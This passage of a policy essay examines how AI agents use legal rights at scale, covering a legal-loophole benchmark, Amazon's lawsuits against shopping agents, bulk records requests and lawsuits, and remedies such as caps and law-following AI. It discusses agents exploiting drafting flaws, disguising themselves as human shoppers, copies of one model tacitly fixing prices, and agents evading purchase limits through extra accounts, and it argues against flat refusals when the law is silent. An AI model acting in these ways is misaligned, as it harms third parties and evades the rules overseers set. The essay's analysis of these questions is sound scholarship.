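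To test whether AI can find such flaws, Sadler and Sherburn asked volunteer lawyers to create legal puzzles. Each lawyer took a real statute in a field they knew, found a clause that much of it depended on, and made a small change that looked reasonable but stopped the law from working. In one puzzle, slightly altered definitions left a range of conduct outside the law's prohibitions, although each definition still matched the plain English meaning of its term. Each puzzle took 3 to 10 hours to write.

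The researchers gave six AI models the original and altered texts. They told each model to act as a reviewer for the office that drafts Australia's laws, find any serious flaw and explain its consequences. Another AI then compared their answers with the lawyers'. In a check of 25 answers, it agreed with human experts every time.

The models did poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 10 per cent, followed by OpenAI's o3 at 6.7 per cent, and o4-mini came last at 1.9 per cent. The margin of error for Gemini's score was 13.5 percentage points, too large to establish that it was better than the others. The scoring may have been too strict, because a model got no credit for finding a real flaw other than the puzzle's one correct answer. But the lawyers had shortened the statutes, which probably made the flaws easier to find.

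These scores are mostly of historical interest because the models date from mid-2025 and could not search the internet. Newer models have since found thousands of real flaws in open-source software. Tracing a definition through a statute is fairly similar work, so current agents might not do as badly.

The test also illustrates that searching for gaps can be useful, since it gave the models the role of reviewers who find mistakes before a law takes effect. The benefit depends on what the searcher does with a gap. Someone who finds a flaw in software can tell its maintainers, who may release a fix within days. Sadler and Sherburn point out that legal flaws often need new legislation, which takes much longer. A principal who reports a loophole also gives up whatever they could have gained from it. Few people will report one unless the agent's developer has decided in advance that the agent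 will not exploit the loopholes it finds.

### Amazon against shopping agents

The best-known dispute about what agents may do when no clear rule applies concerns shopping. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can buy things for its user. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a court's description of how the assistant works. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

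Amazon told Perplexity to stop sending its shopping assistant to Amazon's site, and sued in November 2025. Amazon called the visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity replied that people should be free to choose their own assistants. It also accused Amazon of caring more about showing customers advertisements and sponsored results than about making shopping easier, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025).

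No statute addresses whether a customer may send an AI agent to a shop. In its case against Perplexity, Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1980s federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar Californian law. Facebook had earlier used the federal law against Power Ventures, a company that collected Facebook users' data with the users' consent. The court held that this consent was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stay away. Judge Maxine Chesney followed that decision in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). An appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

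The Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order on 4 August 2026. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's remark that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user accesses Amazon's computers and Perplexity probably does not. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary customers into criminals, and applied the principle that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result.

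Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners should be able to set the terms on which powerful AI agents enter their systems (MLex, 2026). The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling did not give customers a right to shop through an agent. The court said it was not creating a new set of rules for such agents, left other claims against Perplexity open, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. In Hohfeld's terms, Perplexity has at most a liberty under two computer-access laws, and Amazon has no duty to let Perplexity's assistant in.

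Amazon soon changed its approach and took two steps that rely on contract law instead of computer-access law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which it accused of misleading the appeals court.

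This shifts some of the legal risk to shoppers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the internet law scholar Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users. He worries that people could take on serious legal liability just by failing to check every website's terms. But he asks why the law shouldn't support a site owner who has clearly refused access. An agent that serves its user well should at least warn her before she risks her account.

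In its statement on Comet, Amazon argues that shopping agents should operate openly and should respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares them to food delivery apps, which work with the restaurants whose food they sell. Constantin reports that one of Amazon's complaints about Muse is that the agent doesn't identify itself while it browses.

The demand for openness is reasonable even where no law requires it. If an agent identifies itself, the business can object, and a court or legislature can eventually settle the matter. An agent that passes for a human customer prevents the business from raising the issue. The demand for a veto is harder to accept, because it would let every shop decide what help its customers may use, and a blind customer may need an agent far more than the shop needs to exclude it. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells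 advertising shown to people who browse its pages. In 2025 it launched its own feature, Buy for Me, which uses AI to buy from other retailers' websites.

### What Claude's constitution asks

Claude's constitution addresses inadequate laws mainly in connection with political and economic power. It says that existing laws may not prevent harmful concentrations of power, may "fail to account for" highly capable AI systems acting in the world, and may change for the worse. In such cases, it asks Claude to consider the problems that checks and balances are meant to prevent, such as powerful people abusing their position, entrenching themselves, escaping accountability or overriding individual rights. Claude can give weight to preventing these problems even when no current law requires it.

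This means that the absence of a prohibition does not settle what an agent may do. But its scope is fairly narrow. It concerns concentrations of power and treats their dangers as one consideration among many, so it gives Claude no general authority to invent laws it thinks are missing. It does not apply, for example, when a man wants running shoes from a website with unclear rules.

For ordinary gaps in the law, the constitution relies on its general preference for judgement over strict rules. Askell and colleagues argue that rules often don't cover a situation that good judgement can adapt to. They accept that judgement is less predictable and harder for outsiders to evaluate, and they prefer clear rules where mistakes would do severe harm. Kolt and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which AI systems use methods of legal interpretation, such as comparing a new case with decided ones.

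Wendel's objection to private moral judgement is weaker here than it was for winter evictions, because a model that hesitates over the tennis courts does not override a legislature's decision. But its developer's view of fair play still has no democratic authority, so a flat refusal would be a poor response to the lack of a law.

The agent could instead tell the resident that the town has no rule about resale and offer to ask the parks office before reserving anything beyond the games she wants to play. If she objects that the office will say no, she already has some idea of what the town would have decided if anyone had asked.

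## The argument that the legal limit now permits too much

Records requests, lawsuits and tennis bookings raise different problems, but one general argument against the entitlement boundary applies to all of them:

1. An agent may do whatever its principal is legally entitled to do.
2. The reason for this rule is that the law settles how far one person may burden others.
3. People reached that settlement on the assumption that they would use their rights to a limited extent and in familiar ways.
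4. AI agents make that assumption false.
5. The rule therefore now permits acts that its own justification does not support.

The fifth premise is a conclusion drawn from the other four. It concerns only what the law permits, so an agent whose developer accepted this conclusion would still refuse to break the law.

The conclusion also doesn't mean that the acts are wrong. Suppose a trial shows that one tablet of a drug a day is safe. That trial isn't evidence that fifty a day are safe, or that they are dangerous. Similarly, someone who wants an agent to send a thousand requests needs a better reason than "I'm entitled to", but they may well have one.

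The third premise could mean just that lawmakers expected people to use a right seldom, or that the right was acceptable to the people it burdens only because others used it seldom. The argument works only with the second meaning. Lawmakers probably expected few customers to reclaim small overcharges, for example, but nobody agreed to let companies overcharge on that condition. Only some permissions depended on limited use, so anyone who uses the argument has to make it separately for each permission.

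### Does it matter what lawmakers expected?

In 1964 Congress banned employers from discriminating because of sex. Hardly anyone at the time expected the ban to protect gay and transgender employees, but in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) the US Supreme Court held that it did. The Court said it had to apply the words Congress enacted, and that "the limits of the drafters' imagination" were no reason to ignore them.

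A defender of the entitlement boundary can reply to both the second and third premises that the law's authority comes from its text and the procedure that produced it, not from what lawmakers expected. If a legislature gave everyone a right to request records and set no maximum, there is no maximum until it enacts one. Lawmakers write general rules partly because they know they can't foresee every case. People would also disagree about what past lawmakers had expected, so a developer that trained an agent to follow its own guess would be making law in private.

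This is a good account of what officials owe to the public. A council can't refuse a request because Parliament expected it to receive fewer. But the entitlement boundary is a rule about how an agent should use an entitlement that everyone agrees its principal has. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981) that people can have a right to do something they ought not to do. One of his examples is a lottery winner who spends all the money on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to a desperate charity. The winner's right means nobody may stop him, but it gives him no reason to buy the horses.

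Wendel's defence of legal entitlements doesn't give an agent a reason to use them without limit either. It depends on the law having settled a disagreement, and people may never have disagreed about whether one company should be allowed to send 180,000 records requests a year.

The worry about private lawmaking is most serious when an agent refuses to help. An agent does not take away anyone's rights by combining fifty questions into one letter, or by asking its principal whether a weekly request is still useful.

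The developer also has to decide how boldly an agent should interpret the law. *The Limits of Positivist Legal Ethics* (2017) discusses critics who argue that the law can't determine its own application, so lawyers have to bring their own attitude to reading it. One of its examples is Michael Hayden, a senior American intelligence official who defended warrantless wiretapping after the September 2001 attacks. He compared himself to a player running so close to the edge of the field that his "spikes will have chalk on them". A more cautious official could have read the same statutes as giving the government less power.

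The paper replies to these critics that lawyers can still give reasons based on norms established in the community's name, without relying on private morality. This also answers part of the worry about developers. A developer that wants its agent to limit bulk requests can point to public rules on similar conduct, such as data protection law's rule against "excessive" requests.

Some people reject the second premise for other reasons. Simon thinks Wendel is too afraid of anarchy, whereas older writers on legal ethics, such as Pepper, worried about an oppressive state. If Simon is right that lawyers should not defer to the law so readily, the entitlement boundary loses its main justification even without AI.

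Pepper's own justification was autonomy, which seems to favour using rights as much as possible. But other people's autonomy also counts. Because the ten residents filed daily, the rest of their town got far fewer answers from the records office. A defender who relies on autonomy therefore has to explain why those ten should be free to use the right in a way that leaves everyone else who holds it less able to use it.

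### Debt collectors used rights in bulk before AI

American companies were suing millions of people long before they had AI agents. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan report in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026) that debt collection lawsuits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. By 2019 these lawsuits made up 37 per cent of civil cases in Michigan's district courts. If legislatures saw this growth and left the right to sue unchanged, they apparently did not assume its use would be limited, so the third premise looks doubtful.

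This objection succeeds for some permissions. California generally lets a person or company file at most two small claims a year for more than $2,500 each. The legislature plainly considered how often people should use that court, so a company whose agent files two such claims uses the right no more than lawmakers intended.

But the history of debt collection mostly supports the third premise. A civil court tests a claim by hearing the other side's answer, and more than 70 per cent of people sued over debts lose by default because they never respond. At that rate, courts would decide 2.8 million of 4 million cases without hearing from the person sued. According to Curl and colleagues, many of these suits have no merit and are not complicated to answer. The right to sue was easier to accept when people expected defendants to answer. Companies had made that expectation unrealistic before AI.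 Many legislatures have not dealt with the problem, but that doesn't mean they approve of it.

Because bulk use was expensive, companies also concentrated on rights that made them money. Congress could identify debt collectors as an industry, and it restricted their methods in 1977. AI agents let almost anyone use almost any right in bulk, including rights that earn nothing, such as the right to object to a neighbour's extension.

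Using rights in bulk can also repair harm. New York offers people sued over debts a tick-box form, but one box is for raising "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form. New York bans unlicensed people from giving legal advice, so Upsolve asked a federal court to protect its volunteers. It won at first, but an appeals court overturned the order. An AI agent that helped every defendant complete the form would produce millions of extra filings that would probably make the results fairer.

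### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

If both sides have agents, each could limit what the other can achieve. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a well-known version of this idea in his Wall Street Journal article *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, which would give that person an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today.

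Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a longer version of the essay, applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business. It argues that people with competing interests check each other, so the safest course is to give everyone superintelligence. This is an objection to the fourth premise, because opposing agents might restore some of the limits that disappear when acting takes little effort.

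A simple model shows how far this could work. Suppose a plaintiff with a weak case sues for 10,000 dollars. If the plaintiff files x pages and the defendant files y, the plaintiff's chance of winning is

x / (x + 4y)

When both sides file the same number of pages, the chance is 20 per cent. A page costs 50 dollars when a person writes it and 50 cents when an agent does. Each side files the number of pages that gives it the best average result after costs, given how many the other side files.

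| Who has an agent | Plaintiff's pages | Defendant's pages | Plaintiff's chance of winning | Cost to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32 | 32 | 20% | $1,600 |
| Plaintiff only | 740 | 7 | 96% | $370 |
| Both | 3,200 | 3,200 | 20% | $1,600 |

In this model, Zuckerberg is right about fairness but wrong about efficiency. A plaintiff with a weak case almost always wins if only the plaintiff has an agent, and this advantage disappears when the defendant gets one too. But when both sides have agents, each spends as much as it did when neither had one, and the judge has to read 6,400 pages instead of 64.

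The model exaggerates, because real judges impose page limits and are less easily impressed by length. But Curl and colleagues describe a similar race in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents easier to search, but they also gave lawyers many more documents to demand from the other side and to overwhelm it with. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial. Among the 200 largest American companies, average spending on big lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show how much of the cost is due to computers.

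In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, the software consultant Jeremy Daly makes the same criticism of Zuckerberg's essay. He predicts that giving every litigant a tireless machine may lead to "automated attrition instead of justice", and he doubts that everyone would get an equally good lawyer. Meta plans to offer free versions of its AI and to auction extra computing power, which would favour whoever could pay. In the model above, if both sides have agents but the plaintiff's pages cost a tenth as much as the defendant's, the weak case wins 71 per cent of the time.

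In *Human-by-Law*, Rinehart (2026) criticises Zuckerberg for assuming that intelligence is what people lack. Rinehart cites research that found a lawyer's advantage comes more from knowing how to handle procedures and institutions than from abstract legal knowledge. The law also reserves many acts for humans. About a fifth of American jobs require a licence or certificate, and Rinehart asks what use a superintelligent lawyer is if a human lawyer still has to file the motion.

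This claim is too strong for individuals, who may file their own papers in American courts, and more of them now do. Companies usually need a licensed lawyer to file, so part of the old cost remains, and Rinehart's criticism weakens the fourth premise for their lawsuits. The criticism has little effect on the premise for demand letters, complaints and records requests, which anyone may send.

Human roles also limit how much the receiving institutions can speed up. Curl and colleagues expect judges who receive a flood of AI-written work either to take longer to decide cases or to leave more of their own work to assistants.

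Zuckerberg's balance of power depends on people being opponents, but the people waiting for a records office are not. None of them can use an agent to answer someone else's request, so giving everyone an agent only makes the queue longer.

### Would a fair reading exclude the harmful uses?

In 1882 Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. Read literally, New York's statute on wills entitled Palmer to inherit, because it made no exception for murderers. But in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) the state's highest court interpreted the statute as giving him no right to inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

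A defender of the entitlement boundary can therefore object that the fifth premise relies on too literal a view of the law. The boundary already requires a fair reading of the law, and a fair reading considers the law's purpose. Kolt and colleagues hope that developers can train AI to follow the spirit of the law as well as its letter. They point to professional rules that forbid lawyers to make frivolous or abusive claims, and to courts' refusal to read statutes in absurd ways. Kolt suggests building agents with what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view". Unlike Holmes's bad man, people who take this view use legal rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct.

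This objection deals with many of the worst examples. An agent that read the law this way would not exploit a drafting error or start a lawsuit only to exhaust the other side. Schneier's imaginary AI, told to maximize profit within the law, would have far fewer options.

But a law's purpose often supports using it more. Freedom of information laws exist so that people can find out what public bodies do, and a company that asks a town what it buys is doing that. Its four requests a year serve this purpose as well as one, and the purpose doesn't imply a maximum number of requests.

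A defender could set a number by asking how many requests lawmakers had in mind. But that would make lawmakers' expectations part of the law, which the defender denied when relying on its text, and it would concede much of the third premise. If expectations don't count, the boundary permits most bulk use. A reading based on purpose alone excludes perverse uses of a right but usually permits excessive ones.

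### Legal compliance as a lower bound

Kolt and colleagues make a claim much like the fifth premise. They warn that some acts that are harmless when humans do them may be "socially noxious" when AI systems do them with superhuman intellect, speed or scale. For example, large numbers of agents could learn to get around safeguards that regulators designed to stop human traders from manipulating financial markets. The paper doesn't measure such harm, so the experience of courts, records offices and software maintainers is better evidence for the claim.

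The paper concludes that compliance with the law is "necessary, but not sufficient" for AI to be safe and ethical, which is why it calls the law a lower bound. Its main reason is that the law has limited aims and expresses only a small part of what a community values. This is true, but it applies equally to people. A person can legally ignore a friend who needs help, with or without an AI agent. The law's limited aims therefore don't explain why an agent should ever hold back from something its principal could properly do in person. The third and fourth premises explain this restraint, because they concern what changes when an agent acts in its principal's place.

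Even as a minimum standard, the law needs exceptions. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed AI should not obey laws that support genocide or slavery. They also suggest that laws made for humans could slow AI down enough for people to monitor it. This may work where a law requires a human signature or a waiting period, but not where the law requires neither, as with sending a letter.

Kolt describes how regulators could put a lower bound into practice. Claude's constitution includes a few "hard constraints", which Claude must never break, and obeying the law is not one of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that lawmakers could in principle require every AI company's constitution to start with a section that takes precedence over the rest. Kolt proposes that this section could be the law. The company would still write the rest, so the law would take priority without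 being the only limit.

### A tenant's single claim

Whether the argument succeeds depends on which permission is at issue, as three cases show. In the first, a landlord keeps a tenant's $1,200 deposit for no good reason. In the past, she would have given up. Now her AI agent reads the lease, asks her for photographs and drafts a two-page claim, which she files.

The argument fails here because its third premise is false in the relevant sense. Many American states let tenants recover two or three times the deposit if a landlord keeps it in bad faith, which suggests that lawmakers wanted more tenants to claim. The difficulty of claiming protected only landlords who broke the law.

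The answer is the same if 100,000 other tenants file similar claims that month. If the courts fall behind, the causes would be the landlords' conduct and a shortage of judges. If the third premise were only about lawmakers' expectations, she should consider holding back because nobody planned for so many claims. She would then lose her money because other landlords had also kept their tenants' deposits.

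### A firm that disputes every small debt

Suppose a firm receives 10,000 invoices a year from freelancers and small suppliers, all of them correct and averaging 300 dollars. The law allows the firm to ask for proof that it owes the money before it pays. Three in ten suppliers give up when asked, so each query saves the firm an average of 90 dollars. If a query costs 100 dollars in staff time, the firm has no financial reason to question a bill that looks right. If an agent can send the query for 1 dollar, the firm gains an average of 89 dollars per invoice, or 890,000 dollars a year.

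The entitlement boundary already forbids some ways of avoiding or delaying payment. A firm that knows it owes money has a duty to pay, so its agent may not invent a defence or pay late. But an agent that asks every supplier for a purchase order, a timesheet and proof of delivery before payment is due might not break any rule.

The argument succeeds against these routine queries. The right to ask for proof protects customers from mistakes and fraud, and suppliers could tolerate it because customers had little reason to question a correct bill. The agent gives the firm a reason to question every bill. People who accepted the right to ask for proof were not agreeing to let three suppliers in ten go unpaid.

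Zuckerberg's reply works fairly well in this case. If every supplier has an agent that sends the documents within seconds, nobody gives up, so the firm wastes a dollar on each query and would soon stop. But until most suppliers have such agents, the firm can keep the money of those who don't.

The argument fails if the firm's agent instead refuses to pay debts that are too old to enforce. In *Zabella v. Pakel* (1957), a federal appeals court let a fairly wealthy man use a legal time limit to avoid repaying a former employee. According to *The Limits of Positivist Legal Ethics*, the judges thought he was a scoundrel who should have felt obliged to pay an honest debt to an old friend. But legislatures set time limits because evidence disappears and people need to be able to close their accounts, and they knew some honest debts would go unpaid. A firm that uses the time limit against every old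 debt may be behaving as badly as Pakel did, but the reasons for the limit still apply to those debts.

### Two hundred copies that set the same price

The third case is a lawful act that no human could perform. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) lists abilities that AI agents might soon have, including reasoning almost perfectly about what other copies of themselves are thinking. Suppose the owners of 200 holiday flats in one town each let a copy of the same model set their prices. Each copy works out that if it charges 300 dollars a night, the others will too. The copies send each other no messages, but all 200 flats end up costing 300 dollars a night, when competition would have kept the price at 200 dollars.

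Competition law generally forbids sellers from agreeing on prices, but charging the same price without an agreement is usually legal. Some American states have begun to restrict shared pricing software. Suppose this town is in a place without such a rule.

One way to judge an agent's conduct is to ask whether a human who did the same would have broken the law. O'Keefe thinks this test will work less well as agents do things that people can't. Two hundred owners could not have predicted each other's pricing decisions as well as copies of one model can, so a ban on agreements was once enough to prevent most coordinated pricing. O'Keefe suggests that lawmakers may need new rules for deciding when to treat several copies of a model as one actor.

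The argument succeeds here without much dispute over the third premise. Nobody has settled whether copies may set prices in this way, so an agent that relies on the absence of a rule gets no support from the second premise. A court might still hesitate to call the pricing illegal, especially in a criminal case, because there was no agreement in the ordinary sense. But an agent has a public reason to hold back, because the ban on price agreements exists so that sellers compete, and guests pay the extra 100 dollars a night even if the copies predicted it and the owners never agreed on it.

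An act isn't wrong just because it is new. O'Keefe also expects that agents may be able to erase their own memories. Inventors often can't sell an idea without revealing it, and a buyer who has seen it may no longer need to pay. A buyer's agent could read the description, report only whether the idea is worth the price, and then erase what it had read. The law's silence justifies neither this arrangement nor the pricing in the holiday town. But the inventor and the buyer have both agreed to the arrangement and it burdens nobody else, while the guests never agreed to the higher price.

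## What could replace the lost limits

Legislatures and courts can replace a lost limit with a rule that binds everyone. Developers can act sooner by building limits into their own agents, but these limits bind only those agents' users. The remedies also differ in how much they burden ordinary users and how easily a determined user can get around them.

### Abuse of right

Some legal systems forbid people who hold a right to use it in certain ways. Lawyers call such a use an abuse of right. The idea once seemed paradoxical because anyone who held a right was supposed to be free to use it without limit, according to *Nul ne peut abuser de son droit de propriété*, a commentary from AHJUCAF, an association of French-speaking supreme courts.

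France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, accepted the idea in *Coquerel v. Clément-Bayard* (1915). Coquerel had put up 16-metre-high wooden structures topped with metal spikes beside Clément-Bayard's land, and they damaged one of his neighbour's airships. The court upheld an order that Coquerel pay compensation and remove the spikes. He could keep the rest of the structures because Clément-Bayard had not shown that they had done any damage or were bound to. Terré and Lequette (2007), in *Propriété. Caractère absolu. Abus de droit*, summarise the case in two conditions, that the installation was useless to its owner and that its only aim was to harm somebody else.

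Germany has a similar rule in section 226 of its Civil Code. As translated in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, it bars a person from exercising a right if the "only possible purpose" is to damage another.

In *Bradford v Pickles* (1895), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to consider motive. The town of Bradford got some of its drinking water from springs just below Pickles's land. In 1892 he began digging a shaft that discoloured the water and reduced the flow. Pickles claimed to be draining the ground to mine it, while the town alleged that he wanted to make it buy him out. Lord Halsbury thought this disagreement irrelevant because Pickles had a right to divert the water under his own land, "however ill the motive might be".

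German law might not have helped Bradford either, because if Pickles wanted money, damaging the water supply was his way of getting it and not his only purpose. English courts do consider malice in some disputes between neighbours. In 1936 a judge ordered a landowner to stop firing guns on his own land because the landowner was doing it to prevent a neighbour's silver foxes from breeding.

A test of malice doesn't cover most of what AI agents do. When a model writes to companies to recover its user's money, its goal is not to hurt them, and Kolt and colleagues point out that legal concepts such as intent don't transfer easily to AI systems. A court could look at the principal's motives instead, but the principal usually just wants a refund, a booking or a sales lead. Section 226 doesn't apply to an act with any of these purposes, however heavily it burdens other people.

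In 1971 the French court adopted a test that does not require malice. An owner must not cause neighbours damage beyond the "normal incommodities of neighbourhood" (translation from University of Texas School of Law's *Cour de Cassation*). France wrote a version of this test into its Civil Code in 2024. Courts could apply the same idea to a company that sends an office hundreds of times as many letters as anyone else, without asking what the company or its agent intended.

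But this test would not stop parallel use, since each person's single letter is a normal inconvenience. It is also slow, because somebody has to suffer damage, prove it and sue. Clément-Bayard could point to a torn airship, whereas a person whose request waits nine hours longer because of a stranger's letter has almost nothing to show a judge.

### Rules that depend on numbers

A legislature can avoid much of this difficulty with a scale-sensitive rule, whose requirements vary with how often or how fast people do something, or with how many people do it.

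| Rule | Who can impose it | Burden on ordinary users | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against a vexatious litigant | A court | None | Sue in someone else's name |
| Ban on evading a seller's purchase limit | A legislature | None for buyers within the limit | Open many accounts and avoid detection |
| Fee that rises with volume | A legislature, or an agency with power to charge | Small if the first few uses are free | Divide the uses among several names |
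| Cap per person | A legislature, agency or company | Small if few people need more | Divide the uses among several names |
| Proof of identity | A legislature, agency or company | Some for everyone, and most for people without documents | Borrow or buy other people's identities |

Courts have long restricted vexatious litigants, people who keep bringing hopeless cases. In California, a person can qualify in several ways, one of which is losing five cases without a lawyer within seven years, not counting small claims. A court can then require them to get a judge's permission before filing another case. The rule leaves almost everyone free to file, including people who bring many good claims. But cases take months to lose, so an agent could file 500 before the first five ended.

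The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 (BOTS Act) leaves ticket sellers to set and post their own limits, such as six tickets per buyer. It forbids people to circumvent the technical controls that sellers use to enforce those limits, or to sell tickets that they know someone obtained that way. Congress therefore didn't have to choose a limit for every concert, and a fan whose software buys two tickets within the seller's rules commits no offence.

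Enforcement has been slow. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases in 2021, more than four years after the Act passed. In August 2025 it sued a Maryland ticket broker that had allegedly bought nearly 380,000 tickets in about a year through thousands of accounts. The broker allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert that had a limit of six.

A town could deal with the resale of its tennis slots in the same way, by setting a limit of two reservations a week. A council that must answer records requests has less freedom, because it can't limit a right that Parliament created. But Parliament does let an English council refuse a request that would take more than 18 hours of work. In calculating those hours, the council may add together similar requests that arrive within 60 working days from one person or from people acting together. This stops somebody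 from splitting one huge request into fifty small ones, but it doesn't stop a person who asks about a different subject every day, or thousands of strangers whose chatbots all suggested the same question, since the strangers aren't acting together.

Fees that rise with volume can discourage heavy use without deterring occasional users. Suppose the first five requests a year are free, the sixth costs 1 dollar, the seventh 2 dollars, and so on. Someone who sends ten requests pays 15 dollars, while someone who sends one every day pays 64,980 dollars. But a daily filer who can use 73 names can send five requests under each and pay nothing.

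A flat fee is worse for ordinary users, because a person with one claim pays as much for it as a company pays for each of its thousand. It may also fail to limit filings. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* notes that US federal courts charge about twice as much as most state courts, yet their self-represented filings nearly doubled. Britain's employment tribunal fees, the best-measured of these remedies, did reduce claims, but they seem to have deterred good claims as much as bad ones.

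A numerical cap is simpler. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health, which fund most public medical research in the United States, limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the agency suspected that AI had made this possible. Very few researchers had been submitting more than six a year, so the cap did not affect most applicants. The agency also announced that it would reject applications substantially written by AI, but checking for that is much harder than counting applications.

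Caps and rising fees work only if an institution can tell people apart. Checking passports would do this but would burden everyone and discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee asking for records about their own employer. Steven Adler and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A trusted issuer would give each person one digital credential, which they could use to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. People could still lend or sell their credentials, though a cap of five would limit what a buyer gained from each.

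Identity checks don't limit parallel use, because each request comes from a different person. An institution can instead hire staff, publish more answers or deal with urgent cases first. Sometimes it can also drop rules that are triggered by the number of submissions. For example, an English council could send a planning application to committee when an objection raises a serious planning point, rather than when a certain number of letters arrive.

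### What courts did in 2025 and 2026

Much of what courts have done about AI concerns false filings, especially those that cite cases a chatbot invented. In March 2025 a federal judge in Washington warned a self-represented plaintiff about fabricated citations, according to a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray. In January 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago reminded people without lawyers that accuracy and honesty still matter when they use AI, TechSpot reports. Miami-Dade County in Florida requires people to disclose their use of AI and certify their filings, according to AI Directory.

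Judges tend to be lenient with people who aren't lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 cases in a year in which New York state judges issued warnings or sanctions for false material. Six of the cases involved people without lawyers, and none of those people received a large fine.

This leniency protects people who make honest mistakes, but it leaves most of the checking to others. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that several courts have complained about the time judges and defence lawyers spend verifying filings. AI Directory cites a count of 294 American court decisions in 2025 that noted invented material from self-represented litigants. Even if all 294 came from federal courts, there would be fewer than one for every hundred self-represented cases filed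 there that year.

It is unclear whether these measures have reduced the number of false filings. They can do little to limit accurate ones, which will make up more of the burden on courts as models improve. The curl project has already seen this shift. In January 2026 it stopped paying for reports of security flaws, partly because so many were worthless. Accurate reports soon replaced the made-up ones, but it is hard to tell whether that happened because the payments ended or because models improved.

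### Why refusing illegal acts is not enough

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known proposal for building legal limits into agents. It argues that agents should be loyal to their principals but refuse illegal acts, unlike "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this serves the principal and the risk seems worth taking. The proposal gives priority to central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and doesn't require perfect obedience to every law. The case for it is strongest where agents exercise government power, because officials who follow unlawful orders can do enormous damage.

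A law-following agent would refuse to extort money or help a president defy the courts. But even if it followed every law perfectly, it would still send a council its thousandth request, because no law forbids the request. The proposal deals with agents that do things their principals have no right to do, whereas the harm in this case comes from lawful requests.

Law-following agents would still make scale-sensitive rules much easier to enforce. If Congress capped a certain kind of request at 20 per person per year, an agent could read the new law and obey it from the first day. It would also refuse to get around the cap by opening a second account, a tactic that ticket brokers' software uses.

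Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models could help in a similar way. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 and keep people in control of very advanced AI (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) links the draft to growing concern in the industry about keeping AI under human control. Microsoft is still asking for comments (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

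The most relevant rule in Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). An agent facing a six-ticket limit would have to stop at six. But where no limit exists, human control does little to reduce the volume, because the person in control may want that volume.

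OpenAI's Model Spec, its counterpart to Claude's constitution, requires models to comply with applicable laws and ranks instructions in a "chain of command", as Kolt and colleagues note. Under its 2025 versions, agents should also act within an agreed scope of autonomy and control their side effects. These two rules could be more useful against lawful overuse than the duty to obey the law. The agreed scope could include how many requests the agent may make, and the agent could treat the hours clerks spend answering them as a side effect.

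### Looking at a permission's purpose

An agent could interpret a permission by its purpose, as judges often interpret statutes. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an AI system that has a general instruction to "respect privacy" and is asked to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts. They suggest that the system compare the request with similar decided cases and ask what the instruction was meant to achieve. An agent could do the same with a legal right before using it.

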